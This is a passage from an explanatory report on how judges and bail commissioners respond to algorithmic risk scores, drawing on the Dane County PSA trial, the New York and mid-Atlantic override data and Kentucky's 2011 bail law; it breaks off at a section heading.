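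If half the defendants were poor and half were not, these changes would cancel out almost exactly, with an overall rate of about 53 percent in both conditions. A researcher who looked only at that rate would conclude that the assessment had no influence on judges. The judges had experience sentencing real defendants, which makes this study more persuasive than one of online workers, but they still decided on paper, with no lawyers arguing and no one going to prison.

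### Prison professionals and their predictions

Portela and colleagues compared lay people with professionals, using a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the tool Catalan prison staff use. One group came from an online platform. The researchers recruited the other for its members' backgrounds, and it included students and practitioners of data science, criminology and social work, as well as people who used RisCanvi in their jobs. Participants read a list of facts about a prisoner and estimated the chance that he would return to prison for a new crime within two years of release. Some then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own.

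Every group moved its predictions toward the algorithm's and became slightly more accurate. The differences between groups were clearer, with the recruited participants outperforming the online ones. In focus groups afterward, the professionals did not want a fully automated system, but they thought the algorithm would be useful for training, making assessments more consistent, and checking their own predictions in difficult cases.

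These results support human authority more than the online studies do. People with relevant knowledge contributed something useful and could take advice without giving up their judgment. But the group that did well included students as well as prison staff, so its score doesn't measure the staff alone. Asking people to answer twice can also suggest that they ought to change something. Participants who agree to spend an hour on an experiment are also more attentive than an official with many files to review. Portela and colleagues acknowledge that such participants do not face the consequences that professionals' decisions have for prisoners.

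The format of the score also affected accuracy. Portela and colleagues tested one scale that gave the probability of a return to prison and another that ranked the prisoner against others. A developer who chooses between "18 percent" and "higher than four-fifths of prisoners" therefore influences how officials decide.

### A warning that did not change decisions

If people rely too much on a score, one remedy is to tell them about its flaws. Wisconsin's highest court required written warnings to accompany COMPAS scores in the Loomis case. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested the warnings on 878 American lay people with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes.

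The warnings changed how likely participants thought a defendant was to reoffend and how confident they felt. They did not change participants' bail decisions or make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Putting the warnings in plainer language or adding that the machine's accuracy was low made little difference. People followed the advice significantly less only when the researchers combined strong graphic warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, but they ignored it more often when it was closer to the truth.

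A general warning doesn't help a judge tell which scores are wrong. Someone who learns that the tool makes many mistakes can trust it a little less in every case, but then they also discount the scores that are right. Daniel's judge needs to know about the hospital stay, which a paragraph on the limits of statistical prediction doesn't mention. Judges might respond differently from former jurors, since they have legal training and more practice at weighing evidence. They would also see the same paragraph in every file and would probably stop reading it.

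### Bail hearings in Dane County

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-item tool that gave Daniel his scores. Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. Earlier experiments in New York and Philadelphia tested bail guidelines.

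At a first hearing in Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner mainly chooses between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bondsmen to lend the money. The county's decision matrix recommends one or the other, and the commissioner may ignore it.

A clerk numbered new cases in sequence. Staff calculated the PSA for everyone but gave the commissioner a printout only if the case number was even. Only the clerk knew the next number, so a prosecutor couldn't steer a case into one group. In both groups, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defense about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. The formula leaves out most of this information. Unlike participants in most laboratory studies, the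 commissioners therefore had the kind of knowledge that justifies letting people depart from a score.

The trial assigned cases from the middle of 2017 until the end of 2019. The most detailed analyses use 1,891 cases from the first 12 months, counting only each person's first hearing. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare the commissioners' decisions with the tool's recommendations in both groups. Their counts give these rates:

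| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matches the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond although the tool recommends cash bail | 57% of 344 | 48% of 335 |
| Cash bail although the tool recommends a signature bond | 15% of 599 | 11% of 613 |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Commissioners who could not see the recommendation matched it about 70 percent of the time. Seeing it raised the match rate by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the effect is probably real and probably smaller than 10 points. In 1,000 cases, that is a net shift of 56 decisions toward the recommendation, much closer to the 20 in the hypothetical Court A than to the 320 in Court B.

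The commissioners also overrode the tool to be more lenient, which carries more personal risk for them. When they knew the tool recommended cash bail, they still gave a signature bond in almost half of cases. Under the fear-of-blame account, a visible score should make lenient overrides rarer while harsh ones continue. In this experiment, lenient overrides fell by about a seventh and harsh ones by about a quarter. The score therefore moved some people toward release and others toward bail, and the total amount of cash bail hardly changed.

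Imai and colleagues also found hints that the effect differed by sex, which the PSA does not use as an input. Among women, 79 percent got a signature bond without the score and 84 percent with it. Among men, the shares were 74 and 72 percent. They call this evidence only suggestive, and with 400 women in the sample, the difference could be due to chance. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

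### Counting errors that nobody can see

A commissioner can make two kinds of error. A false negative is giving a signature bond to someone who then commits an offense, and a false positive is demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Only false negatives show up in the records, because nobody can observe what a person would have done on a signature bond they were never given. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered this problem while advising a lending company, which could see whether its borrowers repaid but had no repayment data on the people it had turned away.

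Ben-Michael and colleagues get around part of the problem with simple arithmetic. Every defendant belongs in one of four boxes:

| | Signature bond | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out of trouble on a signature bond | *p*₀₀, correct | *p*₀₁, false positive |
| Would get into trouble on a signature bond | *p*₁₀, false negative | *p*₁₁, correct |

Each *p* is a share of all cases. The left column is visible and the right column is not. But because chance assigned the cases, the share of people in the top row should be the same whether or not the commissioner saw the score:

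*p*₀₀(shown) + *p*₀₁(shown) = *p*₀₀(withheld) + *p*₀₁(withheld)

Moving the terms around gives the change in false positives:

*p*₀₁(shown) − *p*₀₁(withheld) = *p*₀₀(withheld) − *p*₀₀(shown)

Everything on the right is in the records. If the score leads commissioners to give signature bonds to ten more people who stay out of trouble, then ten fewer such people must have faced cash bail. The total number of false positives remains unknown, but the change doesn't. (The 2025 article prints this step with a sign reversed, although its final result is right. The earlier version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, has the step right too.)

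The preliminary counts of new offenses that Imai and colleagues published show how this works:

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offense | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new offense | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

With the score, false negatives fell by about 1.1 percentage points. The share of people who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble rose by about 0.7 points, so false positives must have fallen by the same amount. Total errors fell by a little under 2 points, but the standard error on these raw counts is nearly 4 points, so the true change could be zero, a moderate improvement, or a small deterioration.

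Ben-Michael and colleagues did the full calculation with updated outcomes and adjustments for each defendant's characteristics. The score changed some decisions, but the researchers found no significant change in either kind of error for missed court dates, new offenses or new violent offenses. They also found no clear sign that commissioners got better at choosing when to override a recommendation of cash bail.

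Adding up the two kinds of error treats them as equally bad. Someone who disagrees can multiply the change in false positives by a weight, which Ben-Michael and colleagues write as ℓ₀₁. A weight of 0.5 means two needless cash bail orders are as bad as one missed offense. Statistics can't determine the weight, which is one of the things a commissioner with effective authority decides.

### How the tool would have done alone

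An algorithm never made the final decision in the trial. Researchers can still work out what the tool would have recommended in each case and compare that with the commissioner's decision where the two disagreed, which gives a range instead of a single number.

The commissioner did not see the score in 943 cases. In 195 of them, the commissioner gave a signature bond where the tool would have recommended cash bail, and the records show how those people behaved. In another 89, the commissioner set cash bail where the tool would have recommended a signature bond, so it is unknown how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. About 5 percent of people in the trial had a new violent offense. If that rate held among the 195, the commissioner was wrong about about 10 of them and the tool would have been wrong about the other 185, a difference of 175 errors. Even if the tool was right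 about all 89 unknown cases, it would still have made 86 more errors than the commissioner.

For new offenses of any kind, which about 25 percent of people in the trial had, the same calculation shows the tool making at least 8 more errors than the commissioners, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method narrows the range by combining the two groups of cases, and its results follow this pattern. The tool alone would have produced substantially more false positives (needless bail) than the commissioners for all three outcomes, and the excess was especially large for non-white defendants. For violence, the tool's overall error rate was also significantly higher. The tool and the commissioners generally did not differ detectably on false negatives.

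How much this counts against the tool depends on ℓ₀₁, the weight given to needless cash bail orders. For violence, the commissioners working alone were demonstrably better than the tool if three needless orders are at least as bad as one missed violent offense. For missed court dates, they were demonstrably better only if a needless order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. At smaller weights, the data were inconclusive. The tool was not demonstrably better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

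The trial shows that the commissioners were right not to follow the county's matrix automatically, at least if needless bail matters a good deal. If they had, more people who posed no danger would have had to find cash. But the trial does not show that commissioners predict crime better than the formula. When only 5 percent of people commit a violent offense, a rule that gave everyone a signature bond would be wrong about only that 5 percent and would beat both the tool and the commissioners. The comparison therefore favors leniency, and the matrix was harsh. Local policymakers could have raised the score at which it recommends cash bail without changing the formula.

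Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to act as a Dane County judge. It too was harsher than the commissioners and produced many more false positives. This result is weak evidence about the far stronger models of 2026, or about any model that could read the police account and hear the lawyers. But the study shows that researchers can use this method to test a new system on old cases without letting it decide anyone's bail.

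Finally, they searched for the best way to combine the tool with human judgment. The best rule they found for preventing errors about new offenses was to show the score only when the risks of missing court and of a new offense were both fairly high and the violence flag was on. That rule would have cut the error rate by only about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the score.

### Why outcomes stayed the same

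The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers the full 30 months of cases. Its summary again describes modest movement toward the recommendations. The change is easiest to see among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new offense. Commissioners gave 58 percent of these defendants a signature bond without the score and 45 percent with it. Most of the difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less.

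These changes had no detectable effect on outcomes. The share of defendants with a new offense was 27 percent without the score and 28 percent with it. Violent offenses, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either, although the county had considered the tool partly because it was worried about racial disparities.

Griffin and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail decisions barely affected behavior. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would offend or miss court under one bail decision but not under another.

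If the second explanation is right, the error counts are also less informative. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct when the person would have offended on a signature bond. But if that person pays the bail, goes home and offends anyway, the decision still counts as correct even though it prevented nothing. The researchers acknowledge this limit and note that removing it would take stronger assumptions. If the second explanation is right, we also can't judge from unchanged crime rates whether commissioners used the score wisely, since almost any pattern of use would have produced the same rates.

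### What thirty months and a few commissioners can't show

The same commissioners decided cases with and without the score, so differences between commissioners are less likely to skew the comparison. But as in Court B, a commissioner who has seen months of printouts may start to weigh facts as the tool does, even in cases without one. Decisions in the two groups would then grow more alike, and the trial would underestimate the tool's influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that earlier cases did not affect later ones. They use only first arrests to make this more plausible, and cite evidence consistent with it. That restriction keeps commissioners from remembering a particular defendant's score, but they could still learn the formula. A trial that assigned whole courtrooms to work with or without the score would avoid the problem, but it would need many more courts.

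Prosecutors and defense lawyers also saw the printout, so the 5.6 points include the effects of how they used it. A commissioner may have followed the recommendation because a lawyer argued for it. The method also assumes that the score affects defendants only through the decision. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing at which the commissioner, with the defendant present, called the case close and then announced a signature bond in line with the PSA. Hearing that a formula favored his release could conceivably change how a defendant behaves, though the effect is probably small.

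The Dane County trial also involved only a small number of commissioners in one county, which limits how far its results generalize. They may have been unusually lenient or confident, and a commissioner who knows that Harvard researchers are tracking decisions may take more care. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions (2025)* argues that such trials, including this one, need designs that take more account of how people respond to predictions. For example, a commissioner who sees a score in half of all cases might treat it as extra information, while one who sees it in every case might come to treat it as the starting point.

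The county began showing the PSA in every case before anyone knew whether it worked. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a memo from December 2019, announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The researchers still had two years of follow-up to do, and the county's justice council did not hear the results until January 2024. The decision also ended the comparison group, which was the best means of finding out whether the commissioners' independence would last. The trial shows that a new score had little influence on these officials, but it does not show how ten years of using the score would affect them.

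In their review of the wider research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also find little evidence on when overrides improve decisions and when they worsen them.

### Software that public defenders did not use

In a more recent field experiment, reported in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave a prediction tool to lawyers instead of judges. The lawyers were public defenders, whom the state funds to represent people who can't afford a lawyer. The software predicted a client's likely sentence, which could help them evaluate plea offers. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the algorithm predicted sentences more accurately than they did.

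The lawyers used the algorithm so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentences. In interviews, they gave several reasons. Many doubted that fitting new software into a busy routine would be worth the trouble. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked facts they had about a client, even though it predicted better than their intuition. Ethical questions about its design also reduced trust.

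Inertia may explain more of the lawyers' neglect of the software than algorithm aversion does, though the two look alike. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people were put off a formula by seeing its mistakes, and lawyers who hardly open the software see few of those. The lawyers also complain that the tool misses facts, which is the usual reason for letting a judge depart from a score. That can justify setting the tool aside in a particular case without justifying ignoring it in every case.

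The experiment is a reason not to assume that people defer to any algorithm that is available and accurate. It is weaker evidence about courts, because a public defender can ignore a sentence prediction without any loss that others would notice. The Dane County commissioners were also free to disregard the advice they received, but they had to do so in public. A clerk gave them the printout in front of lawyers who had read it too.

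## How often judges depart from recommendations, and with what result

Court records of hundreds of thousands of decisions made outside any experiment show that judges often override recommendations. The records don't directly show whether the overrides were good decisions, but three economists have found a way to estimate this for one American city.

### Overrides in both directions

Records from two larger places show override rates similar to the pair from the Dane County trial. In the southeastern county that Bechtel and colleagues studied, pretrial staff made the recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a large mid-Atlantic city where a tool recommended either release or detention.

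| | Judge was more lenient than a harsh recommendation | Judge was harsher than a lenient recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, score shown | 48% | 11% |
| Mid-Atlantic city | 54% | 12% |
| Southeastern county | 55% | 19% |

In all three places, officials rejected about half of the recommendations to detain someone or require cash bail. If fear of blame mainly drove their decisions, we would expect them to have rejected these recommendations less often than recommendations for release without cash bail.

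Which kind of override is more common depends on how harsh the recommendations are, as well as on the override rates. In the southeastern county, where staff usually recommended detention, judges made 3,635 lenient overrides and 352 harsh ones. The mid-Atlantic tool recommended detention in about 16 percent of cases, which, at the override rates there, works out to roughly 85 lenient overrides and 100 harsh ones per 1,000 cases. Bechtel and colleagues also describe a study by Copp and others of a large southeastern district, where judges agreed with the tool in fewer than half of cases and were usually more restrictive when they departed from it.

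### New York City

New York's judges are the clearest example of harsh overrides. The city's Release Assessment predicts only whether a person will come to every court date. State law points judges to the same question and does not let them set bail because someone seems dangerous. The tool can recommend release on recognizance, which means release without conditions. It can also advise against that, or tell the judge to consider all options. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, compared these recommendations with what judges did at 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023:

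| Most serious charge | Tool recommended release without conditions | Judges followed that recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 83% |

Some of these departures were mild, such as ordering supervised release. But judges set bail or ordered detention in 41 percent of the violent felony cases where the tool recommended release without conditions.

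The tool recommended release for 87 percent of Black defendants, 88 percent of Hispanic defendants and 85 percent of white defendants. In violent felony cases, however, judges released 26 percent of the Black defendants recommended for release, compared with 32 percent of the Hispanic defendants and 43 percent of the white defendants. They set bail for 44 percent of the Black defendants in this group, 39 percent of the Hispanic defendants and 29 percent of the white defendants. After Goh and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the cases, the 17-point gap in release between Black and white defendants shrank to 9 points.

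Much of the gap arose because judges counted criminal records and unstable housing again, though the tool's score already included both. If a defendant's three prior warrants have worsened the score, a judge who then sets bail because of them counts them twice. This double counting does not fit the justification for overrides, which is that judges can notice things the file lacks.

Goh and colleagues call the extra weight statistically unjustified. They may be right, but their strongest outcome figure doesn't prove it. Of the people the tool recommended for release who got out before trial, 90 percent came to every court date. The people judges kept in jail could have been worse risks in ways the tool missed, and nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. New York's statute also requires judges to consider factors the tool leaves out, such as a history of using firearms.

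The match rates also do not measure the tool's influence. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that judges may not have looked at the assessment. A judge who released nearly everyone charged with a misdemeanor and almost nobody charged with a violent felony would produce a similar table without reading the scores. For most charges, Bronx judges released people without conditions at higher rates than other judges, whether or not the tool recommended it. For nonviolent felonies, they followed 72 percent of its release recommendations, compared with 39 to 43 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. This higher rate may reflect local release practices more than trust in statistics.

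The city's experience still counts against a simple version of the argument that routine advice erodes judges' authority. The agency that runs the tool has given judges recommendations since the 1970s, yet they reject its advice in most violent felony cases. The agency introduced the current formula only in late 2019. During the three years of the study, agreement with release recommendations fell slightly across the city and sharply in Queens, where it dropped from 50 to 40 percent for nonviolent felonies. The decline might not last, because three years is a short period and the bail statute changed in 2022.

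### How much judges differ from one another

Individual judges vary widely around these averages. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report from the research organization RAND, looked at cases where the tool recommended release. Fifteen percent of judges followed the recommendation less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time. A defendant with a favorable score could therefore have a good or poor chance of release, depending on the judge.

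The judges' ages, previous occupations and districts predicted some of this variation, but nothing the researchers knew about the judges could explain half of it. When judges departed from the tool, it was often because they gave more weight to the criminal record and the seriousness of the charge than the tool did, as in New York. Judges may be relying on a few simple cues. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a 2001 study by Dhami and Ayton, which found that decision trees using a handful of facts could accurately model bail decisions in Britain.

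Anwar and colleagues also found that judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate. Yet the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges, including those who were detained, reoffended at the same rate. This is surprising because people in jail can't commit offenses in the community, so the stricter judges' defendants ought to have had fewer new offenses.

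One explanation is that the additional people the stricter judges detained were unlikely to offend anyway. Another is that detention prevents some crimes while a person is in jail but causes others later, for instance because the person lost a job. Bechtel and colleagues cite research that found higher rates of arrest and missed hearings after pretrial detention. Under either explanation, the stricter judges' overrides kept many people in jail without a visible gain in safety. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that more people could go free with no effect on public safety if the stricter judges followed the recommendations more often.

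That conclusion applies to judges who often override release recommendations. It doesn't establish that every override is a mistake, or that a judge who rejects advice to detain someone chooses badly. Testing those claims requires an estimate of what would have happened if detained people had been released.

### A city where judges decide before the hearing

The mid-Atlantic city has used a pretrial tool since the mid-2000s. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges' decisions in 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Like the PSA, the city's tool scores defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and on their risk of a new arrest. The recommendation is detention for defendants who score 6 for new arrest, and release, sometimes with check-ins, for everyone else.

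Judges get these scores in a report that also contains facts the formula doesn't use, such as the full charges, whether the defendant has a telephone, and any warning from a pretrial officer. They generally decide before the hearing, based on this report. The defendant then appears by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attend, and the public defender offers only perfunctory information.

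Judges in this city may override the tool for any reason, but they lack one of the conditions for using that authority well. If Daniel were a defendant there, he would probably not get a chance to mention the hospital until after the judge had decided.

The recommendation also affects judges' decisions. As scores cross the line where the advice changes from release to detention, the release rate drops by nearly 14 percentage points. People just above and below the line should be similar, so most of the drop probably comes from the advice and the printed score of 6. These judges had worked with a tool for more than a decade, and it still influenced some of their decisions, though they overrode 18 percent of its recommendations overall.

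### Outcomes that detention hides

To compare the tool with a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, we would need to know how the 80 with the lowest scores would have behaved if released. The judge detained some of those 80, so the selective labels problem arises here too, as in Dane County.

If we assume only the worst or the best about every detained person, the share of judges in this city who do worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. That range is too wide to be useful.

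Angelova and colleagues narrow the range by using how the court assigns cases. The court runs day and night with judges on a rota, so a defendant's judge depends on the shift. Among defendants who arrive at similar times, the assignment is close to random, so each judge sees a similar mix. When a judge releases nearly everyone, the researchers can see roughly how the whole mix would behave.

The researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate, which is the share of released defendants who miss court or get arrested. They then fit a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent, where nobody is in jail and every outcome could be observed. The estimated misconduct rate at that point is 14.7 percent for all defendants, with a standard error of 1 point, and 13.8 percent for defendants the tool would release. Repeating this at other cutoffs gives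 an estimated misconduct rate for the tool at every release rate the judges use.

Extending the line assumes that it stays straight where there are few data points, and it may not. Several judges in this city release almost everyone with a low score, so the line has to be extended only a short distance. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, their main result hardly changed.

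### Comparing judges with the tool at equal release rates

A lenient judge and a strict one can be equally good at telling defendants apart. The lenient judge simply accepts more risk. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with a version of the tool that releases the same share of people:

Δ = (judge's misconduct rate) − (tool's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate)

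A positive Δ means the judge chose worse risks than the tool would have, and a negative Δ means the judge chose better ones. Δ is zero for a judge who overrides the tool only to release more people and always picks those with the next-lowest scores. The measure therefore depends on which people judges choose, not on whether they agree with the policy about how many to detain.

An estimated 90 percent of judges (standard error about 6 points) had higher misconduct rates among the people they released than the tool would have had. On average, their choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. An estimated 69 percent did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be less than half.

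The averages show how even experienced judges could do worse than chance. Out of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, and 15.9 percent of those, or 132 people, missed court or got arrested. If releasing all 1,000 would have led to 147 such failures, the 170 people in jail would have added only 15. Their misconduct rate would have been about 9 percent, lower than that of the people the judges released. This rough calculation has a wide margin of error, but it suggests that judges had jailed many of the wrong people.

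Defendants whom judges released against the tool's advice had a misconduct rate 14.8 percentage points higher than those whose release the tool had recommended, so the high scores helped predict misconduct. That alone doesn't make the lenient overrides wrong, since even risky defendants may deserve release.

The 90 percent figure is the same in a 2022 draft (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang 2022), the 2023 working paper, which added a survey of the judges, and the final article in the *Review of Economic Studies* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang 2025). A more sophisticated machine-learning formula did slightly better than the city's tool and would have beaten an estimated 95 percent of judges.

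### What the better judges do differently

The remaining 10 percent of judges outperformed the tool. This seems to be more than luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half. The data on individual judges are too noisy to rank them reliably, so the researchers compared a group of likely high performers with everyone else.

The two groups of judges had similar experience and politics, and they overrode the tool about equally often for people with similar scores and records. Of the background facts, only a career in law enforcement clearly predicted performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

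The groups differed in how well they used facts outside the formula. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the information the tool uses, then compared the judges' actual decisions with the predictions. The better judges made fewer mistakes than the model of their own decisions, so departing from their usual pattern improved their results. The weaker judges would have made fewer mistakes by following their usual pattern every time.

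The weaker judges were less likely than the better judges to release people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They were more likely to release people with a recorded warning from a pretrial officer, which did predict it. They also used money bail more. Better judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol conditions, or no contact with a victim. Among the 28 judges who answered the survey, the better group gave less weight to race and more to mental health, addiction and what a defendant could afford.

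Most troubling, judges became 5.4 percentage points less likely to release other, unrelated defendants in the four shifts after they handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The judges had usually not released that person themselves. Nearly all of the change came from the weaker judges, and it fell mainly on nonwhite defendants. The misconduct rate among released people barely changed, and the judges' release decisions returned to normal within a few shifts.

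### Judges with other aims

Angelova and colleagues count a decision as accurate if it detains people who would otherwise miss court or be arrested again and releases everyone else. But *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* notes that accuracy may not be a court's only or most important goal, and that people may find a human decision more legitimate than a rule. In Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil argues that when to jail people before trial is a political and philosophical question. On this view, a judge who releases a father so that he can keep his job has not made a prediction error, even if the father later misses a hearing.

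Angelova and colleagues reply first that the law in this city rules out such aims. Bail judges may consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and they are explicitly told this. The researchers also checked whether other aims could explain the result. The result was similar when they counted only violent arrests, which judges might care about more than missed hearings. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the tool, but the more accurate judges also tended to be the fairer ones, which suggests that judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness. Because judges might favor certain groups, such as the young or people facing minor charges, the researchers also compared judges with the tool within groups defined by race, age, education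 and seriousness of charge. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the tool.

This answers the objection fairly well for the average judge in this city. A wish to be merciful can't explain why a judge jails more low-risk people after seeing an unrelated violent case. But the checks can't detect an aim that varies from person to person within a group, such as concern for a sick parent at home. According to the legal reply, a judge with such an aim broke the instructions, but that doesn't show that the judge predicted badly. The reply also doesn't apply to sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims, as Angelova and colleagues acknowledge.

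Money bail causes a separate problem because the study counts a defendant as released if he pays and as detained if he can't. A judge who sets bail at $2,000 and expects the defendant to pay may have meant to release him, even if he ends up counted as detained. Some apparent errors in predicting crime may therefore be errors in predicting who can pay. These are still judicial errors with serious consequences, but a formula that predicts rearrest doesn't address them, and a judge could avoid them by asking what the defendant can afford.

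### Authority that officials use badly

By the tests set out earlier, these judges can depart from the tool and they do, but most fall short on the quality of their reasons, in one of two ways. Some give a relevant fact too much weight, like a judge who thinks an out-of-state address makes someone likely to flee. That judge has effective authority but uses it badly. Others act on something irrelevant, like a judge who jails a shoplifter because of an unrelated murder case.

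So a high override rate is poor evidence that human oversight works. It is also a poor way to find the judges who need help, since the better and weaker groups had similar rates. Pressing every judge to override less would restrain the few who improve on the tool along with the many who don't. Angelova and colleagues suggest that courts teach judges which outside facts matter and give them regular feedback on people they released. Such feedback would leave the judges' authority intact. Binding judges to the score would probably reduce errors in this city, but it would deliberately take away the authority that, according to the erosion argument, they will lose without anyone deciding it.

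Public pressure doesn't seem to improve judges' decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, as we would expect if they feared blame. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and defendants' misconduct changed little. Because the judges' deference was temporary, it looks more like caution under scrutiny than an established habit.

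### Why Dane County's tool did worse than its commissioners

In Dane County, replacing the commissioners with the tool would have led to more errors, mainly through unnecessary cash bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool outperformed nine in ten judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the work of Angelova and colleagues as the closest to their own, but the two studies address different questions.

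The Dane County study evaluated the county's matrix with its existing, harsh cutoff. In cases where commissioners didn't see the matrix's recommendations, the matrix recommended cash bail about 36 percent of the time, while the commissioners ordered it 25 percent of the time. Angelova and colleagues avoid this kind of difference by setting the tool's release rate equal to the judge's. In their city this adjustment was small on average, because the tool recommended detention about as often as judges detained people.

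Invented numbers show how both results could hold in one court. Suppose 50 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent offense if released without cash bail:

| | Judge | Tool at the county's cutoff | Tool at the judge's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail orders | 250 | 360 | 250 |
| Future violent offenders among them | 15 | 25 | 19 |
| Violent offenders missed | 35 | 25 | 31 |
| Needless cash bail orders | 235 | 335 | 231 |
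| Total errors | 270 | 360 | 262 |

At the county's cutoff, the tool makes 90 more errors than the judge. With a higher cutoff and the same formula, it makes 8 fewer errors than the same judge.

Other differences probably matter too. The Dane County commissioners sometimes heard from the defense before deciding, whereas the city's judges relied on a report. The city had developed its tool locally and updated it several times. Its scores predicted misconduct nearly as well as a far more complex formula, while the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County. The trial's few commissioners might also have resembled the city's better judges. The available figures can't show how much each difference contributed, but comparing the commissioners with the PSA at equal rates of cash bail would show how much the cutoff contributed.

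If the cutoff explains most of the gap, the commissioners improved on the matrix mainly by being more lenient, and a rewritten matrix would have made many of their overrides unnecessary. The overrides still worth making would be those that depend on a fact about a particular person. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city handled these badly, though a few handled them well.

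## What happened in the years after adoption in Kentucky and Virginia

According to the erosion argument, judges will override a tool less as the years pass. Kentucky and Virginia are the best places to check this, because researchers there could compare decisions made before a new recommendation was introduced with decisions made years later. In both states the recommendation changed judges' decisions, but its influence seems to have weakened over time.

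### The 2011 law in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, so its judges were used to the idea by 2011. The version in use that spring was a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Most were about the defendant's criminal record, and others were about the current charge, address and means of support. A total of 5 points or fewer was "low" risk, 6 to 13 was "moderate," and 14 to 24 was "high."

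Judges set bail by telephone. A pretrial officer called a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and described the person and the alleged offense, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The officer could mention the risk level but didn't give the points behind it.

Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011, after the number of people behind bars in the state had grown over the previous decade. The officer now had to report the risk level to the judge during their phone call. The law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words to the officer, such as "flight risk," were enough.

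This recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but only 32 percent of defendants had been getting bail without a money requirement. Albright (2025) calculates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a cutoff matching the judges' existing practice would have covered scores below 4, while the legislature's covered scores below 14. Because the formula stayed the same, the law is close to the ideal test described earlier, in which a state changes its recommendations without giving judges much new evidence about defendants' risk.

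### A jump that faded

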